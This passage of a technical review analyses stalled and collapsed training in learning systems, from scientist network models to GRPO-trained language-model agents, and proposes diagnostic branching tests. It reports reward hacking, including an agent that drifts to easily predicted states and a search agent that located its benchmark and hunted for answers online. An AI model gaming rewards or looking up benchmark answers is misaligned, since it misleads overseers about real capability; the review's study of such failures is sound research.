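| Chance that a given scientist gives up on B | 30% | 13% |
| Chance that all ten give up | about 1 in 190,000 | 13% |

Sharing results makes each scientist less likely to be wrong, but when they are wrong, they are all wrong together. Once all ten have given up on B, nobody tests it, so no new evidence can correct them. When the scientists are isolated, at least one almost always keeps testing B, but the others never hear about the results. In a sparse network, one scientist's unlucky results spread slowly enough for others to keep testing B, and their findings can later persuade those who gave up to try it again.

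The effect depends heavily on the model's parameters. With 100 scientists who share everything, the chance that they all give up on B falls from 13% to about 1%, because a run of bad luck is much less likely in 100 tests than in ten. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reported in 2017 that Zollman's result holds only in a small part of the model's range, where the community is small, the tests are few and the methods are nearly equal. *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022) reports 10,000 runs of the model on each of several networks. Most of the networks never reached wrong agreement, which the paper attributes to their size. The model therefore gives little reason to restrict communication in a large field with plenty of data, and is more relevant to a small specialism with costly experiments.

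*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018), which uses the same framework, notes the common view that such models show at most how something could happen. That seems right here, since real scientists also test methods they doubt, change jobs and read old papers.

A community can also get stuck while evidence is still coming in. *Scientific Polarization* (2017) models scientists who treat results as less certain when they come from colleagues whose beliefs they don't share. The community can then split permanently, with one group testing the better method and the other disregarding the first group's results. More tests by the same people won't help much, but results from someone the doubters trust might.

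### Selection for publication counts

Research communities can also over-optimise. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, model laboratories that compete mainly on how much they publish. Successful laboratories' methods spread as other laboratories copy them and former students start their own. Selection for high output leads to poorer methods and more false findings, even if nobody cheats or tries to game the system. This is Goodhart's law with the number of publications as the score and reliable knowledge as the goal.

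For example, suppose 10% of the hypotheses in a field are true, and every laboratory detects 80% of the true ones it tests and publishes only positive results. A careful laboratory has a false-positive rate of 5%. A hasty one has a false-positive rate of 30% but tests 50% more hypotheses in the same time.

| | Careful | Hasty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hypotheses tested | 100 | 150 |
| True findings published | 8 | 12 |
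| False findings published | 4.5 | 40.5 |
| Share of publications that are true | 64% | 23% |

The hasty laboratory publishes 4.2 times as much. If methods spread in proportion to the number of publications they produce, hasty laboratories grow from 1% of the field to 76% in four generations. The average laboratory's output more than triples, while the share of published findings that are true falls from 62% to 26%.

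Whether this counts as over-optimisation depends on the goal. The hasty laboratory produces four more true findings and 36 more false ones. Someone who could easily check every finding might prefer it, but most readers can't, and for them the extra false findings are likely to matter more.

Smaldino and McElreath find that repeating published experiments slows the decline but doesn't stop it. *The natural selection of good science* (2020) presents a model in which laboratories can spend effort on theory to pick out hypotheses that are more likely to be true before testing them. This can restore careful methods even without replication. In the example above, a new reward for reliability could also reverse the decline, as long as some careful laboratories survive for others to copy.

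### Feedback between people and language models

A similar problem can arise when a language model and people learn from each other. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that this loop could leave a population with false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change.

In their mathematical model, one language model and N − 1 people estimate an unknown number. Everyone receives a steady supply of independent, noisy measurements. The language model gives each person's stated belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the language model's belief a weight of λ₂. People treat its belief as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it. Each time evidence passes from the people to the language model and back, its weight is therefore multiplied by

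(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

If this factor is below 1, the echoes die away and everyone approaches the truth. If it is above 1, the weight of old evidence grows faster than new evidence arrives. With a factor of 1.1, evidence from the first ten cycles permanently keeps about 61% of the total weight, so any error in it persists while confidence keeps rising. In a group of 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to push the factor above 1. But Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group gets larger.

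They define lock-in as irreversible, but in their model it lasts only while trust stays high. If trust in the language model falls enough to bring the factor below 1, the old evidence loses weight and new measurements eventually outweigh it. After 100 cycles at a factor of 1.1, the accumulated weight would take about 90 cycles at 0.9 to shrink back.

They also ran a simulation in which GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model, played 100 people and an authority they consulted. The authority's opinions summarised those of the 100 people. On four topics from a Reddit debating forum, opinions began spread out and ended close together, near one extreme or the other. The simulated people received no new evidence, so the experiment shows convergence without testing whether evidence could undo it. Because the same model played every part, its own biases may have determined where the opinions ended up.

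The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations between 167,000 people and versions of ChatGPT over a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the diversity of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in the users' messages. This diversity fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when a new version replaced an old one. When they followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for other factors, diversity declined after new versions on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

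These results only weakly support lock-in. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides its more recent human data, and Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why diversity dropped. The measure also depends on which subjects people write about. Users could write about fewer subjects without changing their minds, or all come to share a false belief while still writing about as many subjects. Qiu and colleagues suggest randomised trials, for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some users. To test for lock-in, such a trial would also have to show people good evidence against their beliefs and measure how much those beliefs change.

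## Experiments that tried to reverse a collapse in language-model training

Testing whether a remedy moves a stuck system is much easier with language models than with people, because trainers can copy the collapsed state and treat each copy differently. Few have done so. An experiment tests recovery only if it applies the remedy to a model that has already collapsed. Verma writes that a policy whose entropy has collapsed settles into a single mode "it can never climb back out of", but his fixes, such as a small entropy bonus or a lower learning rate, are mostly settings for the next run, so they don't test that claim.

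### An agent that learned to be predictable

The most direct attempts are in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, by the independent researcher Yu Wang. Wang used GRPO to train Qwen3 models of three sizes on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. A completed task earned 10 points and a failed one earned 0, so an agent that rarely succeeded had little to learn from. To give it more feedback, Wang had the agent predict features of its next observation, such as its location, and rewarded changes in accuracy:

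prediction reward at step t = λ × (accuracy at step t − accuracy at step t − 1)

With λ = 0.1, these rewards add up over an episode to 0.1 times the difference between the final and initial accuracy. That is at most 0.1 points, which looks negligible compared with 10.

However, GRPO can make this small reward dominate when every attempt in a group fails. Apart from a penalty for invalid actions, the attempts' rewards then differ only by λs, where s is an attempt's overall gain in accuracy. Its advantage is

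(λs − λ × average s) / (λ × standard deviation of s) = (s − average s) / (standard deviation of s)

so λ cancels out. Suppose four failed attempts have gains of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. Their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, whether λ is 0.1 or 0.001. In another group, one success among four attempts would get +1.73, which is hardly more. Without the division, the best predictor would get 0.04 and the successful attempt 7.5.

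The real runs normalised all the steps of a group together, up to 200 values, which allows even larger advantages. The advantages reached about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2 for λ = 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and all three runs collapsed. The invalid-action penalty also contributed to the differences within a group, and Wang didn't log its share. But agents trained with ordinary GRPO had the same penalty and no prediction reward, and they never collapsed.

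The failure reinforced itself because agents drifted towards places where prediction was easy and completed fewer tasks, so more groups consisted entirely of failures. All eleven runs that kept both the reward and the division ended with success rates at or near zero. In ALFWorld, the 1.7-billion-parameter agent first scored zero at step 30, the 8-billion one at step 65 and the 4-billion one at step 85, and all three ended with perfect predictions. A collapsed 1.7B agent visited 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for a healthy one. It also made fewer invalid actions (0.5% against 17.3%), so it would have looked better to someone checking only for valid actions. The title refers to an old puzzle about why a creature that minimises surprise doesn't simply stay in a dark room.

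### Remedies after the collapse

Wang reports three late remedies, and none produced any recovery:

| Remedy | Agent | Training after the first zero score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continue unchanged | 1.7B | 120 steps |
| Fade λ to zero over the whole run | 4B | about 65 steps |
| Stop dividing by the standard deviation, 70 steps after the first zero score | 4B | 50 steps with the change |

Some of these changes worked when made early enough. A 4B agent trained without the division from the start finished with a 51.6% success rate, compared with 49.5% for ordinary training without the prediction reward. Fading λ out quickly, before performance began to decline, gave 40.1%, and discarding groups in which every attempt failed gave 39.6%. The late test of removing the division was also reasonably long, since the 4B agent had reached 34.4% by step 25 before it collapsed.

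Wang's conclusion that only prevention works goes beyond the evidence, because all three late remedies left the agent without any successes to learn from. Once the agent's predictions are always perfect, their accuracy stops changing and the prediction reward is zero. The task reward is also zero because every attempt fails. All attempts therefore score the same, apart from an occasional invalid action, and GRPO has nothing to learn from with or without the division.

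The fading experiment was mostly a failed attempt at prevention. The agent started to decline at about step 57, when λ had fallen only to 0.068. λ was below 0.01 in the last 30 steps, and Wang treats those steps as training without the prediction reward. But λ cancels out, so a small value doesn't by itself make the reward harmless. The reward had lost its influence by then because the predictions were already perfect.

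The evidence is also thin, because Wang tested the fading and the late removal of the division in only one run each, and a single failure is compatible with a success rate of up to 95%. The late removal produced 11 evaluations at zero, but they all come from the same run. None of the few interventions Wang tried worked, but Wang didn't try returning to a healthy checkpoint, resetting any weights, using easier tasks or training the collapsed agent on successful episodes.

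Wang calls the collapsed state absorbing, but the training rule included a small penalty for drifting from the original model. This penalty still pushes the agent back toward that model when all rewards are equal. None of these runs continued for more than 120 steps after the collapse, so it is unknown whether the penalty would eventually restore useful behaviour.

### Entropy that rose again

After the collapse, the agents' entropy rose again, to 0.39, 0.44 and 0.52 from the smallest of the three sizes to the largest. The original models' entropies follow the same order, so the penalty had probably pulled the agents' word choices back towards those of the original models without restoring their ability to do the tasks. By contrast, the entropy of a healthy 4B agent in the same study fell to 0.04 just before its success rate jumped from 28% to 59%. An alarm based only on low token entropy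 would therefore have flagged the healthy agent but not the collapsed ones.

Cody's rule may also miss this collapse if the observer groups the outputs by wording, since the agent could look diverse enough to pass. Grouping them by where the agent goes could let the rule detect the problem, because the entropy of the 1.7B agent's visited locations was 0.09, compared with 0.91 for a healthy agent.

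Diversity can even increase during a collapse. In *Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026) trained four models to give short or confident answers, without rewarding correctness. They described each answer by the entropy of different groups of its tokens. The range of these entropy patterns grew fastest at about the time accuracy collapsed. They didn't try to reverse the collapse.

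### The same collapse with and without an escape

Wang also tried teaching prediction without a reward, by adding a supervised loss that trained the agent to write the correct description of its next observation. None of the three runs with the 4B model collapsed. With the 8B model, three runs that differed only in their random seed went very differently:

- One fell to zero by step 20 and stayed there for 27 evaluations in a row, covering 130 steps.
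- Another scored zero at three evaluations between steps 20 and 30, recovered without help, and completed 85.0% of 140 games in the final test. Ordinary training reached 45.0%.
- The third had reached 71.9% by step 40 and then fell to zero at about step 85.

At step 30, the success rate couldn't distinguish the run that stayed at zero from the one that later reached 85%. Abandoning both as irrecoverable at that point would have discarded the 8B agent with the best final test result. One recovery from two early collapses gives almost no information about how often collapsed runs recover, since the exact 95% interval runs from about 1% to 99%.

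Wang halved the weight of the supervised loss and reran the first seed, and the agent reached 65.1%. This shows that using a lower weight from the start can help, but it doesn't show whether lowering the weight would rescue an agent that has already spent 130 steps at zero.

### How much time a warning gives

Wang proposes an alarm for the collapses caused by the prediction reward. It goes off once entropy has declined at some point, prediction accuracy has reached 95%, and episodes last at least 95% of the maximum length. An alarm based on entropy alone would have gone off falsely, for example for the healthy agent whose entropy fell to 0.04.

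Wang set the thresholds using four collapsed runs, then applied the rule to 14 others. The rule detected all three collapses in those runs, 73, 53 and 13 steps before the success rate fell permanently to 6.5% or less. It also flagged one of the 11 healthy runs. Three detections out of three are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%. Wang didn't apply the rule to five collapses that finished later. The rule also doesn't cover the 8B collapses under the supervised loss, because those agents' episodes didn't reach the maximum length.

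The lead times probably overstate the time available for trainers to act. In the main 4B run, performance began to decline at about step 45, about 40 steps before the first zero score. Wang places the point of no return at the start of the decline, so an alarm 13 steps before the collapse could easily come too late. Nobody tested this by changing the training when the alarm went off.

### Too much supervised training

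A language model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate worked solutions, before reinforcement learning begins. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, tested whether too much SFT makes the later stage less effective. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check.) They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems, saved it after different numbers of passes through the data, and gave each saved model 400 steps of GRPO. The figures are averages over three seeds:

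| Passes of SFT | Success rate per attempt before GRPO | Peak chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds during GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 15.1% | 0.806 |
| 1.9 | 16.3% | 0.750 |
| 2.9 | 15.9% | 0.671 |
| 3.8 | 17.3% | 0.608 |
| 5.8 | 18.7% | 0.481 |

Choosing the model with the highest starting score would therefore have meant choosing the one with the lowest peak. Aphale and Liu attribute the lower peak to entropy, which fell from 0.227 to 0.120 as SFT went on. Lower entropy before GRPO went with a lower peak (rank correlation 0.69). But a high starting success rate predicted a low peak slightly better (−0.75), and both measures change with the amount of SFT, so this experiment can't isolate the effect of entropy.

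In one run from the most heavily trained model, the ten-attempt score fell from 0.527 at step 50 to 0.176 at step 200, and the success rate per attempt fell to 2%. At that rate, about 85% of groups of eight contain no success and so give no training signal. This can explain why the model learned slowly from then on, but not why it got worse. Aphale and Liu suggest that leftover momentum in the optimiser and weight decay caused the decline. Weight decay seems far too weak, because at the strength they used in SFT, 400 steps at GRPO's learning rate would shrink the weights by less than one part in a million.

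The score rose again to 0.331 by step 400 with no change to the training, although the paper describes a self-reinforcing cycle. The model had regained 44% of what it had lost since step 50, so it could still improve even from a success rate of 2%.

They then tried two remedies, with one seed each. Adding a penalty for drifting from the reference model lowered the peak of the most heavily trained model from 0.527 to 0.461. It also lowered the peak of the least trained one from 0.824 to 0.684, so the penalty seems to hinder learning in general. They tested it only at a strength of 0.01.

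The other remedy was label smoothing, which trains the model to leave a little probability on every token in the vocabulary. It raised entropy, but only to a peak of 0.214. Aphale and Liu say the extra probability went to useless tokens instead of alternative solutions. That should have lowered the starting success rate, but it rose from 18.7% to 60.0%. A model that succeeds 60% of the time must score at least 0.6 with ten attempts. The first evaluation, at step 50, was below that, so either performance had already crashed or the two measurements aren't comparable. A lack of varied groups can't have started the crash, because at a 60% success rate, fewer than 2% of groups of eight attempts would all succeed or all fail if every problem were equally hard.

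The label smoothing came before GRPO, and the penalty applied from the start of GRPO, when the model was still scoring well, so neither remedy tested whether the model at step 200 could recover.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. In a separate evaluation with 128 attempts per problem, the models with the least and the most SFT scored 0.597 and 0.553 after GRPO, a gap of 0.044 instead of 0.325. The model with the most SFT also scored higher here than its best average during GRPO. More attempts make the estimate more precise but shouldn't change it on average, so the two evaluations must differ in some other way.

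A second model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, showed no such reversal. It started with success rates of 35% to 41%, and its peaks stayed between 0.861 and 0.891 however much SFT it had received. Heavy SFT therefore doesn't always harm later reinforcement learning, and a higher starting success rate may protect against that harm.

### Going back and taking another path

Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, used a rollback to continue a stalled run. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer difficult questions about images by searching the web, with up to 75 rounds of tool use per question. To decide when to roll back, they compare moving averages of entropy and of the answers' scores with earlier values. They treat the run as collapsed if, for several checks in a row, entropy has dropped sharply while the score has barely changed. They don't report the thresholds or the number of checks.

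A model that has settled on a good solution can meet the same conditions, so the trigger identifies runs worth investigating. Only the retraining can show whether the model had more to learn.

When the trigger fired, Tai and colleagues restored the model and optimiser from step 20, increased the entropy bonus to 0.005 and cut the learning rate by a quarter. The new branch scored 42.3% on a validation benchmark at step 25, higher than the original branch. Its entropy eventually rose, and it drifted from the reference model more slowly.

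This comparison suggests that the original plateau was not the best the model could do from step 20. It doesn't show that the collapsed model could recover, because the rollback discarded that model. It also can't identify what helped. The two branches differed in entropy bonus, learning rate and randomly sampled attempts, and there was only one run of each. Two further branches would help:

- Restarting from step 20 with the old settings would show whether the collapse happens again or was partly bad luck.
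- Applying the new settings to the collapsed model would test recovery directly.

These branches would be practical to run. Generating the attempts took about 25 minutes per step at that stage, so a five-step branch would take roughly two hours, plus the time to update the model.

The validation score may also overstate the agent's research ability. In one training episode, the agent discovered which benchmark its question resembled and visited code and data-sharing sites to look for the answer. Tai and colleagues blocked such pages in their final evaluation, where the model scored 35.7% with a limit of 50 tool rounds instead of 75. They don't say whether they also blocked them in the validation runs. If they didn't, some of the improvement could come from the agent getting better at finding benchmark answers online, which would be over-optimisation rather than better research.

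### Retraining a collapsed model on a correct reward

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on programming problems and rewarded it for being confident in its own output. Accuracy rose at first and then fell, while the average response shrank from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to about 1,000 or fewer at step 100. They then took checkpoints from this training and trained them for another 40 steps, this time with a reward for passing real tests instead.

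The model's test results nearly caught up with those from ordinary training when it resumed from two collapsed checkpoints, but they declined when it resumed from the most severely collapsed one. So the same remedy can largely reverse this kind of collapse at one stage but fail later, at least within 40 steps.

### Which remedies had something to work with

The three studies that continued training from a collapsed state suggest that recovery depends on whether the model still succeeds occasionally:

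| Collapsed model | Remedy | Remaining successes | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Household agent trained on prediction rewards | More training, a fading reward or no division | None in the evaluations | No recovery |
| Coding model after heavy SFT | More of the same training | About 2% of attempts | Regained 44% of the lost score |
| Coding model trained on its own confidence | Reward for passing tests | About 9% of attempts late in the run | Two checkpoints nearly caught up and one declined |

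This pattern fits the way GRPO learns, but the evidence comes from a handful of runs with different models, tasks and measures. The household agent in the 8B experiment is a partial exception, since it recovered after scoring zero in three evaluations. But each evaluation covered only 32 episodes, so it could have missed a low success rate.

The household agent's failures therefore don't show whether remedies that supply successes would work. The agent might succeed at easier tasks, as the graph-search model did. It could be trained on a healthy agent's successful episodes without first having to succeed by itself. Resetting some of its layers, or averaging its weights with the original model's, might also restore enough useful behaviour for the task reward to work again.

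Showing that even one of these remedies almost never works would take more than two weeks of computing. A 150-step run with the 4B agent took 18 to 24 hours on eight processors, so a 50-step rescue attempt would take six to eight hours. Putting the recovery probability below 5% would require 59 failures and no successes, which would take 15 to 20 days on that machine. A single success would refute the claim that the agent is irrecoverable, so it makes sense to try the strongest remedy first. For this agent, that is probably training on successful episodes.

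## Which tests tell the conditions apart

The most informative tests change something in a copy of the stalled model and compare the result with an unchanged copy. Because rescue attempts can take days of computing, trainers would prefer to rely on measurements that leave the model alone, such as the size of its weights, its entropy or its loss, but all of these can mislead.

### Why one indicator is not enough

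Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, tested four measurements that researchers had linked to loss of plasticity: the size of the weights, the rank of the weight matrices, the rank of the features, and the share of inactive units. They trained 128 small reinforcement-learning agents on tasks made from photographs or handwritten digits. Every 5,000 steps they copied each agent, trained the copy for 2,000 steps to reproduce new random functions of the images, and recorded its remaining error. The original agent then resumed training.

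For each of four measurements, Lyle and colleagues found one task where higher values went with more plasticity and another where they went with less. Larger weights went with a greater loss of plasticity in agents that saw photographs, but a slightly smaller loss in agents that saw digits. They conclude that a measurement whose correlation reverses like this cannot be the cause. This is a little too strong, because a real cause can show the wrong correlation if a second cause varies along with it. But the reversals rule out all four as general-purpose indicators, since someone with a new task wouldn't know which direction to expect.

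More recent work found similar problems. Wang and colleagues, who constructed the stuck network with near-maximal rank, also tested how often each indicator picks the checkpoint that will learn more. On a regression task, the share of active units picked correctly about 67% of the time. On handwritten digits with shuffled pixels it managed only 35% to 39%, which is worse than tossing a coin. (Their scoring counts a tie as an error, which may explain part of this.)

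The label-based measure that did so well on their regression task, "optimization readiness", was right about 90% of the time on the shuffled digits. If G is the length of the average gradient, L the loss, and V the variance of the gradient from batch to batch, then

readiness = (G²/L) × G²/(G² + V)

The best of the rank measures reached 86% to 87% on the same task, so the advantage there was modest. Readiness is also easy to misread. The one-parameter learner with minima at −1 and 1 has exact gradients, so V is zero and readiness is G²/L. This is about 4 close to a minimum and about 0.000000000004 at x = 0.000001, near the maximum. The nearly finished learner scores a trillion times higher than one that will cut its loss from 0.25 to below 0.01 in about 150 steps. The measure predicts the proportional gain from the next few steps, as intended, but that gain can be tiny even when a learner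 has a lot left to learn.

A model can develop a problem that doesn't show up in its loss on held-out text. In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) trained small language models on ordinary text and tested whether they could still learn to continue repeated sequences. While the models were losing this ability, their validation loss fell smoothly from 5.46 to 1.63, which would have looked like healthy progress.

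### Checklists that combine several signs

*When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* gives a checklist for telling healthy convergence from a poor local optimum. In healthy convergence, the reward levels off at a high value, and entropy falls gradually and levels off slightly above zero. The policy's distance from the reference model stays stable, as does the clip ratio, which is the share of tokens whose update the training rule cuts off for being too large. In a poor local optimum, the reward stops improving, entropy drops quickly towards zero, and the clip ratio stays high without any useful change in the policy.

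These signs are very easy to monitor, and a run that shows all the bad ones is worth investigating. But the checklist has no thresholds, and a healthy run can look alarming. The household agent's entropy, for example, fell to 0.04 just before its success rate doubled. The paper also treats falling test performance as a sign of a local optimum, but a model whose test results fall while its reward holds steady may instead be over-optimised or overfitted, and these problems need different remedies. The best evidence that ordinary GRPO had stopped too early came from a separate run, in which Qwen3-4B averaged 65.0 on six sets of maths problems with a modified update rule, compared with 61.6 under GRPO.

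*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes automatic warnings that compare the reward with task success. One goes off if the average reward is above 0.5 while the success rate is below 20%, which suggests that the agent is collecting reward without finishing the task. This is the right comparison for detecting over-optimisation, but the paper reports false alarms, and whether the reward crosses a fixed threshold depends on its scale. Verma's search agent ended with a reward of 0.50 and 19.9% exact matches, almost exactly on both thresholds. Doubling every reward would have triggered the warning without any change in the agent's behaviour.

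Ran, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *An Important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers*, add a comparison with a known better solution. They studied searches in which a language model proposes candidates, receives their scores and uses them to propose more. In their rule, strong support for a harmful collapse requires three conditions together:

| Condition | Designing molecules | Speeding up programs for graphics chips |
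| --- | --- | --- |
| A gap to a known better solution | Best score below 4.3, when the best known is 4.699 | At least twice as slow as an expert's program |
| A narrowed search | At most 3 effective core structures among the top 50 molecules | At most 2 effective methods among the 10 fastest programs |
| A long plateau | Later gain of at most 0.01, with 30% of the budget left | At most 10% of the remaining gap closed, with 30% of the budget left |

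The effective numbers come from entropy, so a structure that appears once among 50 molecules adds little to them. A run that shows the gap but meets only one of the other two conditions gives limited support. Of 161 runs, 55.3% met all three conditions and another 23.0% gave limited support.

The gap between a run's result and a known better solution separates collapse from good convergence. On one simple programming task, all 25 runs produced programs more than twice as fast as the expert's, and 24 of them had narrowed to two methods or fewer. An alarm based on narrowness alone would have flagged almost all of these successes. But the gap test works only if somebody knows a better solution. For the molecules, that solution was the best result of 100 earlier runs, so an ordinary run could fall short of it through bad luck without being stuck.

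The search may also be unable to close the gap. To test this, Ran and colleagues told the language model the design idea behind a known good solution after 40% of the molecule budget had been used. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the average best score rose from 3.998 to 4.699, equal to the best known score. With Claude Sonnet 5, it rose from 3.975 to 4.485. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 did not improve.

The failure of the late hint is very little evidence that the Qwen searches were stuck for good, because Qwen couldn't use the hint even in a fresh search. When it had the hint from the beginning, its average fell slightly, from 4.091 to 4.020. Any test of this kind therefore needs a fresh system that gets the same treatment.

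### Adding a new head without changing the output

Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, designed an intervention specifically for diagnosis. They divided a game-playing network into an encoder, which processes the image, and a head, which turns the result into a predicted value for each action. At the moment of the test they froze the old head and added two identical new heads with random weights, one trainable and one frozen:

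output = old head (frozen) + new head (trained) − copy of new head (frozen)

Suppose the old head predicts 5.0 for an action and both new heads give 0.3. The output is 5.0 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 5.0, the same as before. If training later moves the first new head to 1.1 while the second stays at 0.3, the output becomes 5.8. The encoder also keeps learning, and the number of trainable parameters stays the same.

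Resetting the head would also supply fresh weights, but it would immediately change the agent's behaviour. The agent would then see different parts of the game, so any improvement could come from exploration. Plasticity injection initially leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged.

Nikishin and colleagues trained agents on 57 Atari games for 200 million frames each and compared copies with and without an injection at 25, 50 or 100 million frames. In Phoenix, the original agent had stopped improving, and the injection doubled its final returns (points per game). In Space Invaders, the original was still improving, but the injected copy improved faster towards the end. In Robotank, the agent was learning normally and the injection did not help.

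In Assault, the agent was stuck at about 2,800 points and the injection made no difference, so the researchers looked at the game itself. At about that score, enemies start to arrive from the sides, and the agent has to shoot left and right, which it had previously learned was useless. They concluded that exploration was the obstacle. This is plausible, but they inferred it from a video of a strong player. Forcing a copy of the agent to shoot sideways would have tested this directly.

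Across all the games, they judged the improvement consistent in 12, minor in 18 and negligible in 24, and the effect negative in three. Their percentage gains for individual games use the best of the three injection times, and choosing the best would produce an average gain even if the injection did nothing. That can't explain a doubling, but it could explain some of the small gains.

The paper describes restored plasticity as "our best interpretation" of the improvements, because plasticity is hard to define and measure. Resetting only the optimiser's running averages had little effect, which rules out one alternative explanation. But the frozen heads stay in the network and make it larger, so the extra capacity could also contribute to the improvements.

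The result also depends on which treatment is tried. Resetting layers, adding noise to the weights and widening the network made no significant difference to the overall score, while injection improved it by about 20%. Anyone who had tried only resets would have concluded that plasticity wasn't the problem. Resets may have failed because the agent then has to relearn from stored experience, and it had stored only the last 4 million frames.

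Injecting one part of an agent at a time can help locate the fault. In *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated walker with an actor, which chooses movements, and a critic, which estimates future reward. Training on slightly altered copies of the images kept the agent plastic, but only if it began early. Adding the altered images late did not revive the agent, and they call its loss of plasticity irrecoverable. Yet in the same study, injecting the critic after a million steps of training without altered images improved performance markedly, so the loss was irrecoverable only when altered images were the sole remedy.

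### Raising the drive

A model may fail to learn a skill because its data contain too little of it, or because the model can no longer respond to such data. Dong proposes to separate these cases by adding more of the relevant data. In Dong's theory, a skill forms at the rate

sites × attempts × drive × e^(−βK) − destruction

The sites are attention heads (the components that select which earlier tokens to use) that other tasks do not yet use. The drive grows with the share of training data that exercises the skill. K is the number of missing parts that must come together at once, and β sets how much harder each one makes this. More drive raises the rate only while free sites remain, because without them the first term is zero.

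Dong varied how long models trained on plain text before adding repeated passages. Models given these passages from the start learned to continue them in about 506 steps. After a delay of 600 steps, they needed 1,108. After a delay of 3,600, they still had not learned 4,400 steps after the passages were added. Doubling the share of repeated passages failed to fix this in all three attempts, but adding new pairs of attention heads sometimes worked. Dong concludes that the models lacked available attention heads rather than a strong enough training signal.

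But more drive alone did revive an aged model in another experiment. Revival failed when repeated passages made up 60% to 69% of the data, but worked in two of three runs at 71% and in both runs at 72% or more. So the model must still have had some usable sites, and the failed doubling showed only that the doubled dose was too weak. A fresh model with 70 million parameters needed a share of about 28%, so ageing had raised the required dose roughly two and a half times, which is more informative than a single pass or fail result.

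Dong also located the damage, by making four copies of each of six aged models:

| Part reset to random weights | Models that learned the skill |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0 of 6 |
| Query and key weights, which determine where a head looks | 6 of 6 |
| Value and output weights, which determine what it passes on | 0 of 6 |
| The whole attention block | 6 of 6 |

The copies shared a starting state and differed only in the reset, so the query and key weights must have been the obstacle. The skill is simple and the models are small, so the same repair may not work elsewhere, such as in a collapsed agent.

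### A procedure for a stalled run

These experiments suggest an order of work:

1. **Check the learning signal.** Confirm that the grader works, that the learning rate is above zero, and that some groups of attempts have mixed rewards.
2. **Compare the score with an independent measure of the goal** at several checkpoints. If the goal peaked earlier, the system is over-optimised. If it never improved, the score was probably bad from the start.
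3. **Branch from one saved state.** Continue one copy unchanged as a control, which also tests whether the system only needs more time. In the other copies, change one thing each: correct the reward, force exploration, or restore plasticity.
4. **Give a fresh system the same treatments**, to find out whether they work at all.

The saved state has to include the optimiser's running averages as well as the weights. The trainers should fix the training budget in advance and judge every branch by how well it meets the goal, since scores under two different rewards aren't comparable. Four branches that each run for a tenth as long as the original training add 40% to its compute, and the fresh systems add more.

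The settled, misled and stranded two-option learners, which look identical from outside, are a useful test case for this procedure. Each picks B once in a million choices. Suppose each branch lasts 10,000 steps, and forced tries of B count as ordinary choices, with A's score as the baseline.

| Branch | Settled | Misled | Stranded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continue | Stays with A | Stays with A | Stays with A |
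| Correct the score | Stays with A | Stays with A | Stays with A |
| Force tries of B | Stays with A | Stays with A | Even odds after about 70 tries |
| Correct the score and force tries of B | Stays with A | Even odds after about 50 tries | Even odds after about 70 tries |

The misled learner has a wrong score and also almost never tries B, so fixing only one of these problems doesn't work. Trainers who tested only one change at a time would wrongly conclude that the learner was irrecoverable. When each change fails on its own, they should test combinations before giving up.

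The results of real branches are harder to read:

| Result | Diagnosis it favours | Remaining doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The control improves as much as the other branches | Training had only paused | It may soon stall again |
| Only the corrected reward helps | Over-optimised but recoverable | The new reward may just give a clearer signal |
| Only forced exploration helps | Stranded on a poor option | Any demonstrations may have taught a new skill |
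| Only restored plasticity helps | Loss of plasticity | The treatment may also have added capacity |
| Nothing helps, but a fresh system does better | Irrecoverable with these interventions | A stronger treatment or a combination might work |
| Nothing helps, and a fresh system does no better | Converged, or limited by the task or the design | All the treatments may have been too weak |

Chance differences between branches are a common source of error. With 320 test questions and an accuracy near 50%, the gap between two branches has a standard error of about four percentage points, so a gap of less than eight points could easily be noise. Testing every branch on the same questions reduces this noise. The trainers should then repeat the most successful branch with a new random seed, for the same reason that a chosen checkpoint needs a second test.

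A branch can also fail because the switch itself does damage. Adam, a common optimiser, divides a fast-moving average of the gradient by the square root of a slow-moving average of its square. When the gradient suddenly grows, the numerator catches up before the denominator. With the usual settings, a jump from almost zero to a constant gradient pushes the update to about 6.6 times the learning rate by the twelfth step, compared with 1 for a steady gradient. This is one way shuffled labels can make a network's units inactive, and Lyle and colleagues prevented it with different optimiser settings. The switch to a corrected reward may therefore need to be gentle for the test to be fair.

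### What each mistake costs

| True condition | Mistaken diagnosis | Likely response | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Converged on a good solution | Stuck | Change settings and continue | Wasted computing and possibly a worse model |
| Temporarily stalled | Converged | Stop | The improvement still to come |
| No learning signal | Converged | Stop | A model that only needed easier tasks or a better reward |
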